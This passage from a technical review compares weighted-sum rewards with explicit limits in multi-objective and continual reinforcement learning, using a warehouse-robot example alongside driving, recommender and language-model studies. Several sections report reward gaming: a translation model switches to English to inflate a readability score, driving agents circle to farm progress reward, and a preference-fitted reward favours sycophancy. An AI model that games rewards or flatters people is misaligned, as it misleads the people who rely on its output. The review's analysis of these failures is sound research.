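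In Fruit Tree Navigation, none of the agents adapted when the rule changed. They all got stuck on an outcome that suited the first rule and stayed with it through the whole sequence. The mask made no difference, with the masked agent scoring 0.270 and the unmodified one 0.269. EWC scored 0.380, but only because it got stuck on a slightly better outcome. Deschamps and colleagues suspect that its penalty helped the agent explore before it settled, since other penalties unrelated to memory brought similar improvements.

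The standard measures of continual learning did not reveal this. Backward transfer, the change in performance on old rules after the agent learns new ones, was 0 for the stuck agents, as it would be for an agent with perfect memory. Forward transfer, as defined here, is the average utility on rules that the agent hasn't trained on yet, so any agent that earns some utility on them scores above zero. A warehouse robot that always ran in careful mode would also forget nothing and earn some utility under most new rules. A better sign of learning is whether average utility over the large set of rules rises during training. The masked agent's final value was 0.126 above its average over the sequence in Four Room and equal to that average in Fruit Tree Navigation.

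### A separate learner for each need

The agents so far use one network at a time to serve all the objectives. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each objective its own learner. The agent must keep four internal levels near their set-points in a grid world with four resources, while all four levels slowly run down. It learns during a single run of 30,000 steps without resets.

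The two designs compared have the same total number of parameters. One is a single learner whose reward is the reduction in overall drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The other has four learners, each with a reward for only one need. At every step, each learner estimates the value of every action. The agent adds up the estimates for each action and usually takes the action with the highest total.

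The agent with four learners did well with almost no random exploration, while the single learner needed a carefully chosen amount. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner's choices help the others explore, because an action that satisfies hunger may take the thirst learner somewhere new. Halfway through another test, they held one of the four levels at 20, far above its set-point of 5, regardless of what the agent did. The agent with four learners kept the other three levels steady. With the single learner, they drifted and did not clearly recover.

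Part of the single learner's trouble probably comes from its reward formula rather than from having only one learner. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an urgent need reduces the reward for meeting the others, and here the urgent need could never be met. With one level stuck 15 units off, correcting a deviation of 1 unit in another earns about 0.002 instead of 1. A single learner could avoid this problem by using a plain sum of four separate drives.

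The same group's larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in various environments. The agents with separate learners again explored without being forced to and were robust when the environment changed. They also still coped as the number of conflicting needs grew.

Abels and colleagues found the opposite in their own setting. Learning the best possible return for each objective separately and then weighting the estimates performed poorly. Each learner calculates its estimate as if it will control every later action. Suppose the main aisle leads to a choice between fast mode and careful mode, and the side aisle leads to a mode that scores 8 on both objectives. The delivery learner values the main aisle at 10 based on fast mode, and the safety learner also values it at 10, but based on careful mode. The robot chooses the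 main aisle because its total is 20, compared with 16 for the side aisle, but once there it can earn only 10. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount of 0.5, so rewards more than a few steps away hardly counted and this error may have done little harm. It would matter more for a robot that has to plan a whole shift.

Learning several compromises can also help when priorities stay the same but the environment changes. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) trained agents on Hopper while varying its physics. They then scored policies from across the multi-objective agents' fronts with the same reward they had used to train a scalar agent. In six test environments, the best policies from several multi-objective agents beat the scalar agent by large margins. The highest-scoring policy on a normal floor leaned forward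 for speed, while the highest-scoring one on a slippery floor gave more weight to keeping the body upright.

That comparison favours the multi-objective agents because their best policy for each floor is chosen after the scores are known. The scalar agent had the same number of attempts, but only one learned behaviour. A working robot would have to find out which policy suits the floor, and a scalar agent that could detect a slippery floor might learn both ways of moving. Still, the scalar agent did not find the careful gait, even though that gait scored higher under its own reward function.

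### Keeping old skills is a trade-off too

Protecting an agent against catastrophic forgetting makes it slower to adapt to new priorities. EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, settles this conflict with a weighted sum:

loss = loss on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the network's parameters, θᵢ\* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on θᵢ. A single number λ sets how strongly the agent protects everything it learned before.

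Gradient episodic memory, by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, uses constraints instead. The agent stores some examples from each old task and accepts only parameter updates that don't increase the loss on any old task's examples. It replaces any other update with the closest one that meets this condition.

For example, suppose an old skill needs the first of two parameters to be 0 and doesn't depend on the second, and a new skill works best with both at 1. If the new loss is the sum of squared distances from 1, EWC with λ = 1 moves the parameters to (0.5, 1), which damages the old skill and leaves the new one imperfect. Gradient episodic memory moves them to (0, 1), which preserves the old skill completely but leaves the new one worse than EWC does. The choice between weights and limits therefore also arises inside the learning algorithm, with similar strengths and weaknesses. Gradient episodic memory's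 limit protects a skill that nobody needs any more as strictly as the robot's ability to avoid people.

A single penalty weight doesn't suit every case. In experiments by Deschamps and colleagues, adding EWC raised final utility from 0.514 to 0.584 in Four Room but lowered it from 0.832 to 0.781 in Minecart. They attribute the drop to a penalty that was too restrictive for Minecart.

The best balance between training on current and past weights also depends on how quickly priorities change. Abels and colleagues compared an equal split with training only on the current weights or only on randomly chosen past ones. With ordinary memory and sudden jumps in the weights, the equal split had a regret of 0.253, against 0.347 for current weights only and 0.288 for past weights only. When the weights drifted, training only on the current ones did as well as the equal split, at 0.221 against 0.222.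 Under steady drift, the agent had no time to specialise in one set of weights, so protection against forgetting was less important.

Good scores on memory tests can also be misleading. Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent can appear stable because it has stopped learning, as in Fruit Tree Navigation. It can also preserve old skills by replaying all its past experience or keeping a separate model for every task, but then its storage or computation keeps growing. They also describe a "stability gap", in which performance on an old task drops sharply during a change and later recovers. A test that measures only final performance will miss this drop, but even a temporary loss of safety skills could be serious for a robot that works around people.

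### Noticing that something has changed

In most of these experiments, someone tells the agent about the change. CORe3 is told when a new task begins and which objective each reward belongs to, and the agents in Minecart and Four Room immediately receive the exact new weights or rule. Some of this help is realistic, since a warehouse owner can tell a robot that safety now matters more. Meinert and colleagues count a person's instruction as part of an agent's ordinary experience unless it labels the task or marks where it begins. It is less realistic to expect the owner to supply a precise formula, or anyone to warn the robot that its distance sensor has begun to drift.

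*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) removes this help by having the agent infer the weights from its recent experience. Its example is a hungry person in a queue who at first weights morality at 0.8 and energy at 0.2. As time runs out, the weights shift to 0.3 and 0.7, and the person pushes in. At each step, the agent considers several plausible sets of weights and acts on the one with the highest predicted score. In tests where events changed the objectives, the agent performed better after the change than agents with fixed weights.

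But these may not be the owner's weights. Part of the training pulls the weights into proportion with the returns the agent is getting, to discourage it from pursuing goals it can't reach. If the warehouse robot earns 10 on deliveries and 2 on safety, that pulls the weights towards 0.83 and 0.17, so safety counts for less the worse the robot is at it. A Lagrange multiplier does the opposite by raising the weight on safety whenever safety falls short. The queue doesn't require changing preferences either. As with the can-collecting robot and its battery, a fixed reward could produce the same behaviour if the state included hunger and the time left.

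Most of the tests are also episodic. A Minecart agent that adapts badly to new prices still starts its next trip from the base, whatever mistakes it made on the last one. A robot in a real warehouse isn't reset this way. Dulberg and colleagues' single run without resets is closer to the robot's situation, but the resources in their grid world never run out and the set-points don't change.

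## Whether fixed weights protect an objective from being sacrificed

An agent that keeps learning can sacrifice an objective even if its weights stay fixed. Suppose the warehouse robot's owner sets the weights at 0.4 for deliveries and 0.6 for safety. Careful mode scores 0 for deliveries and 10 for safety, which gives a weighted sum of 6. Fast mode scores 10 and 0, which gives 4, so the robot works in careful mode. Then it learns to deliver twice as fast. Fast mode now scores 20 and 0, which gives 8, so the robot switches to it and its safety score falls from 10 to 0.

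The mode with the higher total reward switches abruptly from careful to fast once fast mode makes more than 15 deliveries. An engineer who watched only the total reward would see it rise slowly from 6 and have no reason to worry.

If the owner instead sets a limit, asking for as many deliveries as possible with an average safety margin of at least 3, the best schedule is fast mode on 70% of days and careful mode on 30%, both before and after the improvement. This schedule averages 7 deliveries and a margin of 3 before the improvement, and 14 deliveries with the same margin afterwards. The Lagrange multiplier on safety has to rise from 1 to 2, because each extra unit of margin now means giving up two deliveries instead of one. If the multiplier stayed at 1, the robot would work in fast mode every day.

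The switch to fast mode may be correct if the owner accepts the trade-off that the weights imply. With weights of 0.4 for deliveries and 0.6 for margin, three deliveries make up for two units of margin, so 20 deliveries make up for more than 13 units, and the robot gives up only 10. But an owner who tried several weights and kept the ones that led to careful behaviour never endorsed that trade-off in general. They only chose among the options the robot had at the time.

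### Harm that arrives late

Discounting can also leave an objective unprotected. In the trade-off that Meinert and colleagues describe, between an immediate benefit B and a certain penalty d steps later, the penalty has to be at least B/γᵈ to deter the agent. That figure grows very quickly with the delay. With γ = 0.99 and a benefit of 1, it is:

| Steps until the harm | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
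| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 152 |
| 1,000 | about 23,200 |
| 2,000 | about 537 million |

Suppose the robot can save time by bumping a shelf that will collapse 1,000 steps later, and the designer has set the penalty for a collapse at 30,000. The discounted penalty is about 1.3, which outweighs the time saved if that time is worth 1. If the robot becomes twice as productive and the time saved is worth 2, the same penalty no longer deters it. When the collapse is only 100 steps away, the discounted penalty is about 11,000, but by then the robot may be unable to prevent the collapse.

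Uncertain timing makes the effective weight even harder to predict. If the shelf is equally likely to collapse after 10 or 990 steps, the penalty keeps about 45% of its value on average. If the shelf is certain to collapse after 500 steps, the same average delay, the penalty keeps less than 1%.

Meinert and colleagues conclude that an explicit limit on safety or risk suits a harm that the agent should avoid whenever it occurs. But the designer has to choose carefully what to limit. A distant collapse would barely count toward a limit on discounted harm, just as it barely counts in a discounted reward, and no single collapse would change a long-run average. A limit on the probability that a shelf ever collapses would avoid both problems.

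### What published driving rewards imply about crashes

Some published weighted rewards give safety too little protection. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives normally but crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

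The other two passed that test, so Knox and colleagues applied a harder one to all nine. They calculated how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and a trip that ends in a crash earns −99. Driving then breaks even at 99 completed trips per crash. If a trip is 10 km and the crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 995 km.

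Under all nine reward functions, a car could crash more often than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States and still be acceptable. Even under the strictest, the acceptable crash rate was about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for such a teenager. That estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,000 to change the comparison. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

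How these weights were chosen helps explain the result. All eight research teams that described their reward design had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way suit the learning algorithm and the amount of training used in the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final version for longer, which is the warehouse robot's problem on a smaller scale.

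Designers also have a practical reason to set low crash penalties. A car that is still learning and faces a realistic penalty may learn, correctly, that it isn't good enough to drive, and stay parked. If a completed trip earns 1, a car that crashes on one trip in ten should refuse to drive when the penalty for a crash is more than 9. For a car that crashes on one trip in a thousand, the threshold is 999. The penalty a car can face and still choose to drive therefore rises as the car improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it gradually to its true value, which the designer sets in advance. This works only if someone raises the penalty as planned and the car practises where crashes are harmless.

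*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists combining conflicting objectives among the main challenges in driving, and adds that the right reward depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road.

### Objectives missing from the sum

No weight can protect an objective that the designer left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value.

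They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, that state has every attribute omitted from the robot's score at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute, and get a better score.

This isn't always disastrous, because the omitted attributes might matter little. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical cause of this decline, because each further gain on the included attributes is worth less while losses on the omitted ones accumulate.

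Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, none can fall below 0, and the system maximises only the first two. If it shifts resources evenly, it first reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the highest possible total, 20. It then continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the total is 14.1, less than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculation, the designer eventually ended up worse off whichever two scores the system maximised.

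Updating the objective can prevent this. At each review, the person lists the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement quality, because they are scarce. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four attributes are equally valuable, and the person should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep increasing the person's utility until that point, as long as the robot never wastes resources and the reviews are frequent enough. If the robot can also leave all unlisted attributes unchanged, a suitable series of updates leads to the best possible state.

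Those conditions are demanding. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute its objective doesn't list for a tiny gain, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person also has to notice changes in attributes that are hard to measure, like community well-being, and the robot must not interfere with the updates.

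The theorems apply to any objective that rises with the listed attributes, whether or not it is a weighted sum. They are therefore a strong argument against keeping an incomplete objective for an agent's whole life, but they give no reason to prefer separate rewards to a weighted sum. A warehouse robot with separate scores for deliveries and battery charge, but none for safety, would also neglect safety.

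### Rewards that work only up to a point

Some of the most direct comparisons of fixed weights with limits come from work on language models. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, using reward models that predict how people would rate an answer. The predictions are imperfect, so pushing a reward model's score too high can make the answers worse, for example by making them wordy. A fixed positive weight keeps rewarding higher scores even after the answers start to get worse.

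Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same purpose, such as asking a question. An average of several other measures of text quality stood in for human judgement. Maximising either reward raised this quality score at first and then lowered it. The points at which the score began to fall shifted when both rewards were considered together, so the designer couldn't safely find them for each reward separately.

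The fixed-weight method maximised a weighted sum of the rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The two most successful constrained methods instead kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to reach its turning point. One treated that value as a minimum and the other as an exact target. Both scored higher on quality than the fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues used the best weights from ten preliminary runs and used another ten runs to find the turning points.

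When the fixed-weight method and the constrained, exact-target method were trained for three times as long as the settings were designed for, the constrained method was more stable. For an agent that never stops learning, this stability matters more than the difference in quality, because there is no final step for which anyone could tune the weights.

Limits did not always help, though. A third constrained method, which maximised the weighted sum while capping each reward, did worse than the other two, probably because its training was unstable. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low also reduced quality. Every method needed some access to the true measure of quality, which for a deployed agent would mean asking people. The experiment used only one small model and two rewards, so it demonstrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how often limits solve it.

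Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the usual guarantees, including Zahavy and colleagues', cover only the average over training, not the final policy and multipliers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for language models trained on one main objective, with minimum levels set for the others.

### How one reward drowns out the rest

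Newer work has found a different way for a weighted objective to get lost. It concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO scores them and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With several rewards, engineers usually add them up and apply the formula to the total.

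Subtracting the group average removes whatever the answers' scores have in common. A reward that is the same for every answer therefore has no influence, whatever its weight, while a reward that varies widely has a lot. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the remaining differences to a standard size. If all the answers in a group are equally accurate, even trivial differences in style produce a full-sized update.

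*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method applies the advantage formula to each reward separately and adds the results, which makes both correlations 0.71.

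They tested this on translation into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The table shows results for a Llama model translating into Japanese. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which another language model chose the trained model's translation over one from the same model before this training.

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
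|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Add, then only subtract the average | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Normalise each, then add (MO-GRPO) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

When asked for readable Japanese in one example, the GRPO model answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability. GRPO reduced accuracy below its starting level in all five combinations of model and language, while MO-GRPO never did. In the third row, leaving out the division by the standard deviation helped but didn't solve the problem, so the division is only part of the cause.

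Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify another loss of information, caused by normalising the total reward. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can pass or fail two tests. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It then rescales the results across a whole batch of questions. On competition mathematics, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO for one small model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more answers short.

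Others have since adopted or adapted the idea, including *Decomposer* (2026), which turns music notation into programs, and *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images. *BalCapRL* proves that adding before normalising gives the same signal to any trade-offs with the same total. This is not necessarily a fault, because if the owner's weights are right and equal, routes that score (6, 2) and (2, 6) are equally good and should get the same signal. Giving the same signal for different totals, as in Liu's example, is harder to defend.

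Separate normalisation also has a drawback, because it ignores how large a difference is. Suppose the warehouse robot makes two attempts, scoring (2, 5.01) and (8, 5.00) for deliveries and safety. The second attempt makes six more deliveries, and its safety score is only 0.01 lower. Normalised separately, the two differences have the same size and opposite signs, so they cancel, and the robot learns nothing from the comparison. The method protects safety by changing the effective weights according to the spread of the scores, and nothing ensures that these are the weights the owner wanted.

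Normalisation also doesn't stop a model from favouring easy objectives. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often improves the easy one regardless of the weights. Raising the weight on the harder objective helps only if the increase is large enough, and sometimes not even then. Making the easy reward conditional on reaching a threshold score on the harder objective worked better.

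For the warehouse robot, the designer could count deliveries only on days when the safety margin is at least 3. Fast mode would then be worth 0 however many deliveries it made, and the robot would stay in careful mode even after its speed doubled. An ordinary penalty for unsafe days is weaker, because enough deliveries can outweigh it. If each unit of margin below 3 subtracts an extra 2 points, fast mode is worth 0.4 times its deliveries minus 6, and it overtakes careful mode at 30 deliveries. The conditional rule is still a single scalar reward with fixed numbers, but it is not a weighted sum.

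### Adjusting the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, compared fixed weights with two methods that adjust the weights according to the model's progress. They trained language models on mathematics problems, rewarding accuracy, brevity and clarity, using three sets of fixed weights and three learning algorithms.

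Their first method increases the reward when the model reaches a new compromise that expands its Pareto front. It beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, with mixed results in the other five. The method multiplies the whole weighted sum by a number between 0.5 and 2, so despite the paper's title, it never changes the balance between objectives. It therefore tests the value of rewarding progress more than the value of changing priorities.

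The second method does change the balance, by shifting weight towards objectives whose training signal is likely to produce the most overall improvement. In the main example it produced better Pareto fronts than all three sets of fixed weights. But it is designed to use training effort well, not to protect any particular objective. An objective that has stopped improving could lose weight, which might be a mistake for a robot whose safety is already good and needs to stay that way. A Lagrange multiplier responds to how far safety is from its required level, regardless of whether safety is easy to improve.

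The fixed weights had surprisingly little effect. Under GRPO, accuracy was 0.832 with a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.837 with a weight of 0.25. Either the three objectives hardly conflicted in this task or the weights gave the designer little control over them. In both cases, the experiment is a weak test of whether using fixed weights sacrifices an objective.

### When the environment changes

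A robot can also abandon safety because safety has become harder to achieve. Suppose a new floor surface cuts the safety margin in every mode by 40%. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted score of careful mode falls from 6 to 3.6, while fast mode still scores 4 because it had no safety margin to lose. The robot therefore switches to fast mode, even though the floor has become more dangerous.

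If the average margin must be at least 3, the robot would instead split its time evenly between fast and careful modes, averaging 5 deliveries and a margin of 3. For this to happen, the multiplier has to rise from 1 to about 1.67. It rises by 0.1 for each missing unit of margin, as before, so the margin falls short by a total of about 6.7 units during the adjustment.

Continual change does more harm than a single change like this. Suppose the floor stays the same and fast mode improves by one delivery every day. The multiplier then has to rise by 0.1 a day to keep up, which requires the robot to fall short by one unit a day on average. Its margin would settle around 2 instead of 3 for as long as the improvement lasted. A larger step size would shrink the gap but would cause bigger swings between modes. Alternatively, the owner could set the floor above the level that is needed.

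The language-model experiments do not show how well limits hold up when conditions change. Moskovitz and colleagues trained for longer but kept the same kind of conversations throughout. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved a guarantee for a single endless run, but it assumes that the environment's rules never change. Meinert and colleagues describe methods that limit the probability or severity of rare harms, but found no evidence that an agent can revise such limits while it learns continually. The arithmetic favours limits over fixed weights after a change. It also suggests measuring the safety margin while the agent adjusts, as well as the average once it has settled down.

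### Bad weights or a bad method

Defenders of scalar reward can fairly say that most of these failures come from wrong or missing terms. The driving rewards penalized crashes too lightly, the recommender's objective left out two things its designer cared about, and the readability measure was faulty because it gave English text a score of 0.99 in a test of Japanese. Splitting the reward into separate objectives fixes none of these errors. Knox and colleagues describe agents that drive in circles to collect a reward for progress, and an agent with a separate progress objective could learn to do the same. They add that most of their tests also apply to multi-objective methods, because somebody still has to choose how to combine the objectives before the car can drive.

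They also suggest expressing every objective in money as a better way to set the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so an extra one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. This weight is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks rather than on how a car behaves, so it doesn't become wrong when the car improves. The method works well for the warehouse example if the owner accepts putting a dollar value on safety. An owner who wants a guaranteed minimum margin still needs a limit or a conditional reward.

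*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) offers evidence that measuring objectives separately can matter more than the rule for combining them. Williams trained separate preference models for principles such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and combined their scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum and the worst-off rule. All seven produced better language models than a single overall preference model did. In a comparison using a small version of GPT-2, the differences between the seven were indistinguishable from noise.

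That result counts against the idea that a weighted sum usually sacrifices an objective, at least when the objectives are mostly compatible. But one weight in the same experiment did sacrifice an objective. Williams fitted the weights to a set of human preferences, and sycophancy was the only principle to get a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more flattering answers. The weighted sum would therefore have rewarded flattery. Since sycophancy had its own score, the designer could see this and set the weight to zero without collecting new feedback, although the weighted sum would then agree slightly less well with the same human preferences.

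## Whether keeping objectives separate is worth its cost

An engineer who adds the objectives into one reward can train a single policy with a standard algorithm. Keeping them separate requires learning several estimates, usually for many possible weights, and then asking someone which compromise they want. In the related field of multi-task learning, researchers have found it hard to outperform a plain sum with more elaborate methods.

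### Sums and specialised optimisers

In multi-task learning, one neural network learns several tasks at once, and a change to the network that helps one task can harm another. Specialised optimisers such as PCGrad try to manage these conflicts. PCGrad computes a separate change for each task, and when two changes conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several such optimisers with minimising the unweighted sum of the tasks' errors. No optimiser consistently beat the sum on three image benchmarks. On the benchmark with 40 tasks, training with PCGrad took about 35 times as long as training with the sum.

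For reinforcement learning, Kurin and colleagues trained one network on 10 or 50 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. None of the optimisers had a significantly higher success rate than the sum. Training on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad or either of two other optimisers. Earlier studies had found that PCGrad did better than the sum, but Kurin and colleagues eliminated the difference with standard techniques, such as a larger memory of past experience and better reward rescaling. They suspect that the optimisers work partly by preventing overfitting, which methods that need less computation also do. They don't rule out settings where the sum does worse.

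*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) similarly argues that a sum with well-tuned weights can match the optimisers. But Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) found a limit to this in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, which analyses simple linear networks in which all tasks share one layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible error at once. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any weights lead to it. If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete for its capacity, and weighted sums generally miss some Pareto-optimal solutions, especially balanced ones. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) acknowledges that weighted sums can miss solutions but does not find this to be a problem in practice.

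The analysis by Hu and colleagues also shows why multi-task results are weak evidence about the warehouse robot. A large enough network can learn both to open a drawer and to press a button, but no network, however large, lets the robot drive at full speed past people and keep its distance from them, because those objectives conflict in the warehouse itself. Like the weighted sum, the specialised optimisers also produce only one compromise, whereas the main attraction of multi-objective learning is a choice of compromises. Kurin's experiments are good evidence against complicated optimisers, but they don't test whether that choice is worth having.

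### More objectives, more to learn

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) measured part of the disadvantage of training one policy for many possible weightings. It trained a preference-conditioned policy to make a simulated humanoid copy recorded human movements, with seven objectives such as accurate foot positions and smooth motion. Ordinary training with equal weights converged faster and was still somewhat ahead when training ended. This is unsurprising, since the preference-conditioned policy also had to learn to handle every other set of weights.

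The number of possible weightings grows quickly. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are this many:

| Objectives | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weightings | 11 | 66 | 286 | 8,008 | 3,268,760 |

A single network can generalise between similar weightings, so it doesn't need a separate training run for each, but it must still be trained on a good spread of them. Coverage sets also tend to grow, because a policy must match another on every objective to dominate it. When Alegre and colleagues tried 8,192 random weightings, no resulting policy dominated another, so a user who didn't know the right weights could not have ruled out any of them.

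Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most existing methods handle only two to four objectives. Their own approach compresses a long list of rewards r into a shorter one:

r′ = Ar

The entries of the matrix A are positive and each row adds up to 1, so each compressed reward is a weighted average of the original ones. A second network reconstructs the original rewards from the compressed ones, and training adjusts A to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. This works best when objectives are correlated, as waiting times in neighbouring traffic lanes often are.

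The entries have to be positive so that any policy in the convex coverage set for the short list is also Pareto-optimal for the original objectives. If another policy were better on one original objective and no worse on the rest, it would score higher on every weighted average, so the first policy could not be the best for any weights on the short list.

Park and Sung compressed 16 objectives to four in a traffic-light task, where each objective was the waiting time in one incoming lane. Hypervolume was 38 times as high as with envelope Q-learning on all 16. With 16 objectives, a gain that large could come from policies that lie only about 26% further from the reference point on each one (1.255¹⁶ ≈ 38). When they dropped the requirement of positive entries, hypervolume fell to zero. On a moon-landing task with five objectives compressed to three, hypervolume rose by a factor of 8.

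Compression removes some of the choice that separate objectives are meant to provide. If the method averaged the warehouse robot's safety and battery scores into one number, the owner could no longer raise the weight on safety without also raising the weight on the battery. The method chooses averages that preserve information about the rewards, but they may not preserve the distinctions the owner cares about.

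### Thousands of simulations at once

Much of the remaining burden is computing time, which has fallen sharply. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a graphics processor. Its algorithm, MORLAX, trains a network that takes the objectives' weights as input and outputs the parameters of a complete policy.

MORLAX was compared on five simulated robots with AMOR, which already used a graphics processor, and with an earlier method that runs on ordinary processors. Each method was timed until it reached the lowest of the three methods' final hypervolumes. MORLAX was 26 to 271 times faster than the earlier method and up to 19 times faster than AMOR. On the humanoid, MORLAX took about 92 seconds, AMOR 23 minutes and the earlier method 7 hours. AMOR was faster on the simplest robot, taking 54 seconds to MORLAX's 144.

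MORLAX also learned a range of walking styles for a model of BRUCE, a real humanoid robot, with six objectives in 2 hours and 11 minutes. AMOR's training took five days, although on a different robot and task. MORLAX still requires someone to define every objective in advance, and it uses only weighted sums.

Parallel simulation speeds up ordinary training as well, so it isn't by itself a reason to keep objectives separate. It helps mainly before deployment. A robot working in a warehouse has a single stream of experience, and it can use a simulator only if the simulator is updated as the building changes.

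### Why the best next step can spoil the plan

Standard value-based algorithms such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. A weighted sum allows this split, but a nonlinear utility function generally doesn't, because applying it to the total reward gives a different result from applying it to each reward separately and adding the results.

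Adding a running total of past rewards to the state fixes this when the goal is to maximise average utility, but not when it is to maximise the utility of the average return. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows why with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship takes cargo to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route, a direct route with pirates, or an unreliable teleporter.

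| Route | Outward: success | Outward: average time | Return: success | Return: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The owner wants the lowest average time with at least an 88% chance of completing the round trip. The best fixed plan is to go out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average, since the ship makes the return leg only if it survives the outward leg.

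Q-learning with this threshold finds a different plan. At the far planet, the agent always returns directly, because the direct return has a 90% chance of success, which meets the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one. Going out directly as well would then succeed only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the teleporter would do worse still, so the agent goes out indirectly. This plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 on average, so the plan the agent missed dominates it.

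A tally of past rewards doesn't help, because every ship that reaches the far planet has a tally of 0 on the success objective. The right choice of return route depends on the share of ships lost on the way out. If 10% are lost, the return leg must succeed at least 97.8% of the time (0.88/0.9) for 88% of ships to complete the round trip, and only the indirect route is that reliable.

A weighted sum avoids the Bellman problem but does no better with fixed plans. The only fixed plan it can produce that meets the threshold is going indirectly both ways, which takes 22 units of time. If the owner accepts a random choice between plans, mixing two plans that can be found with weighted sums beats all of these. Teleporting out and returning indirectly on 65% of trips, and going indirectly both ways on the rest, succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average.

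### Repairs that need the learning to stop

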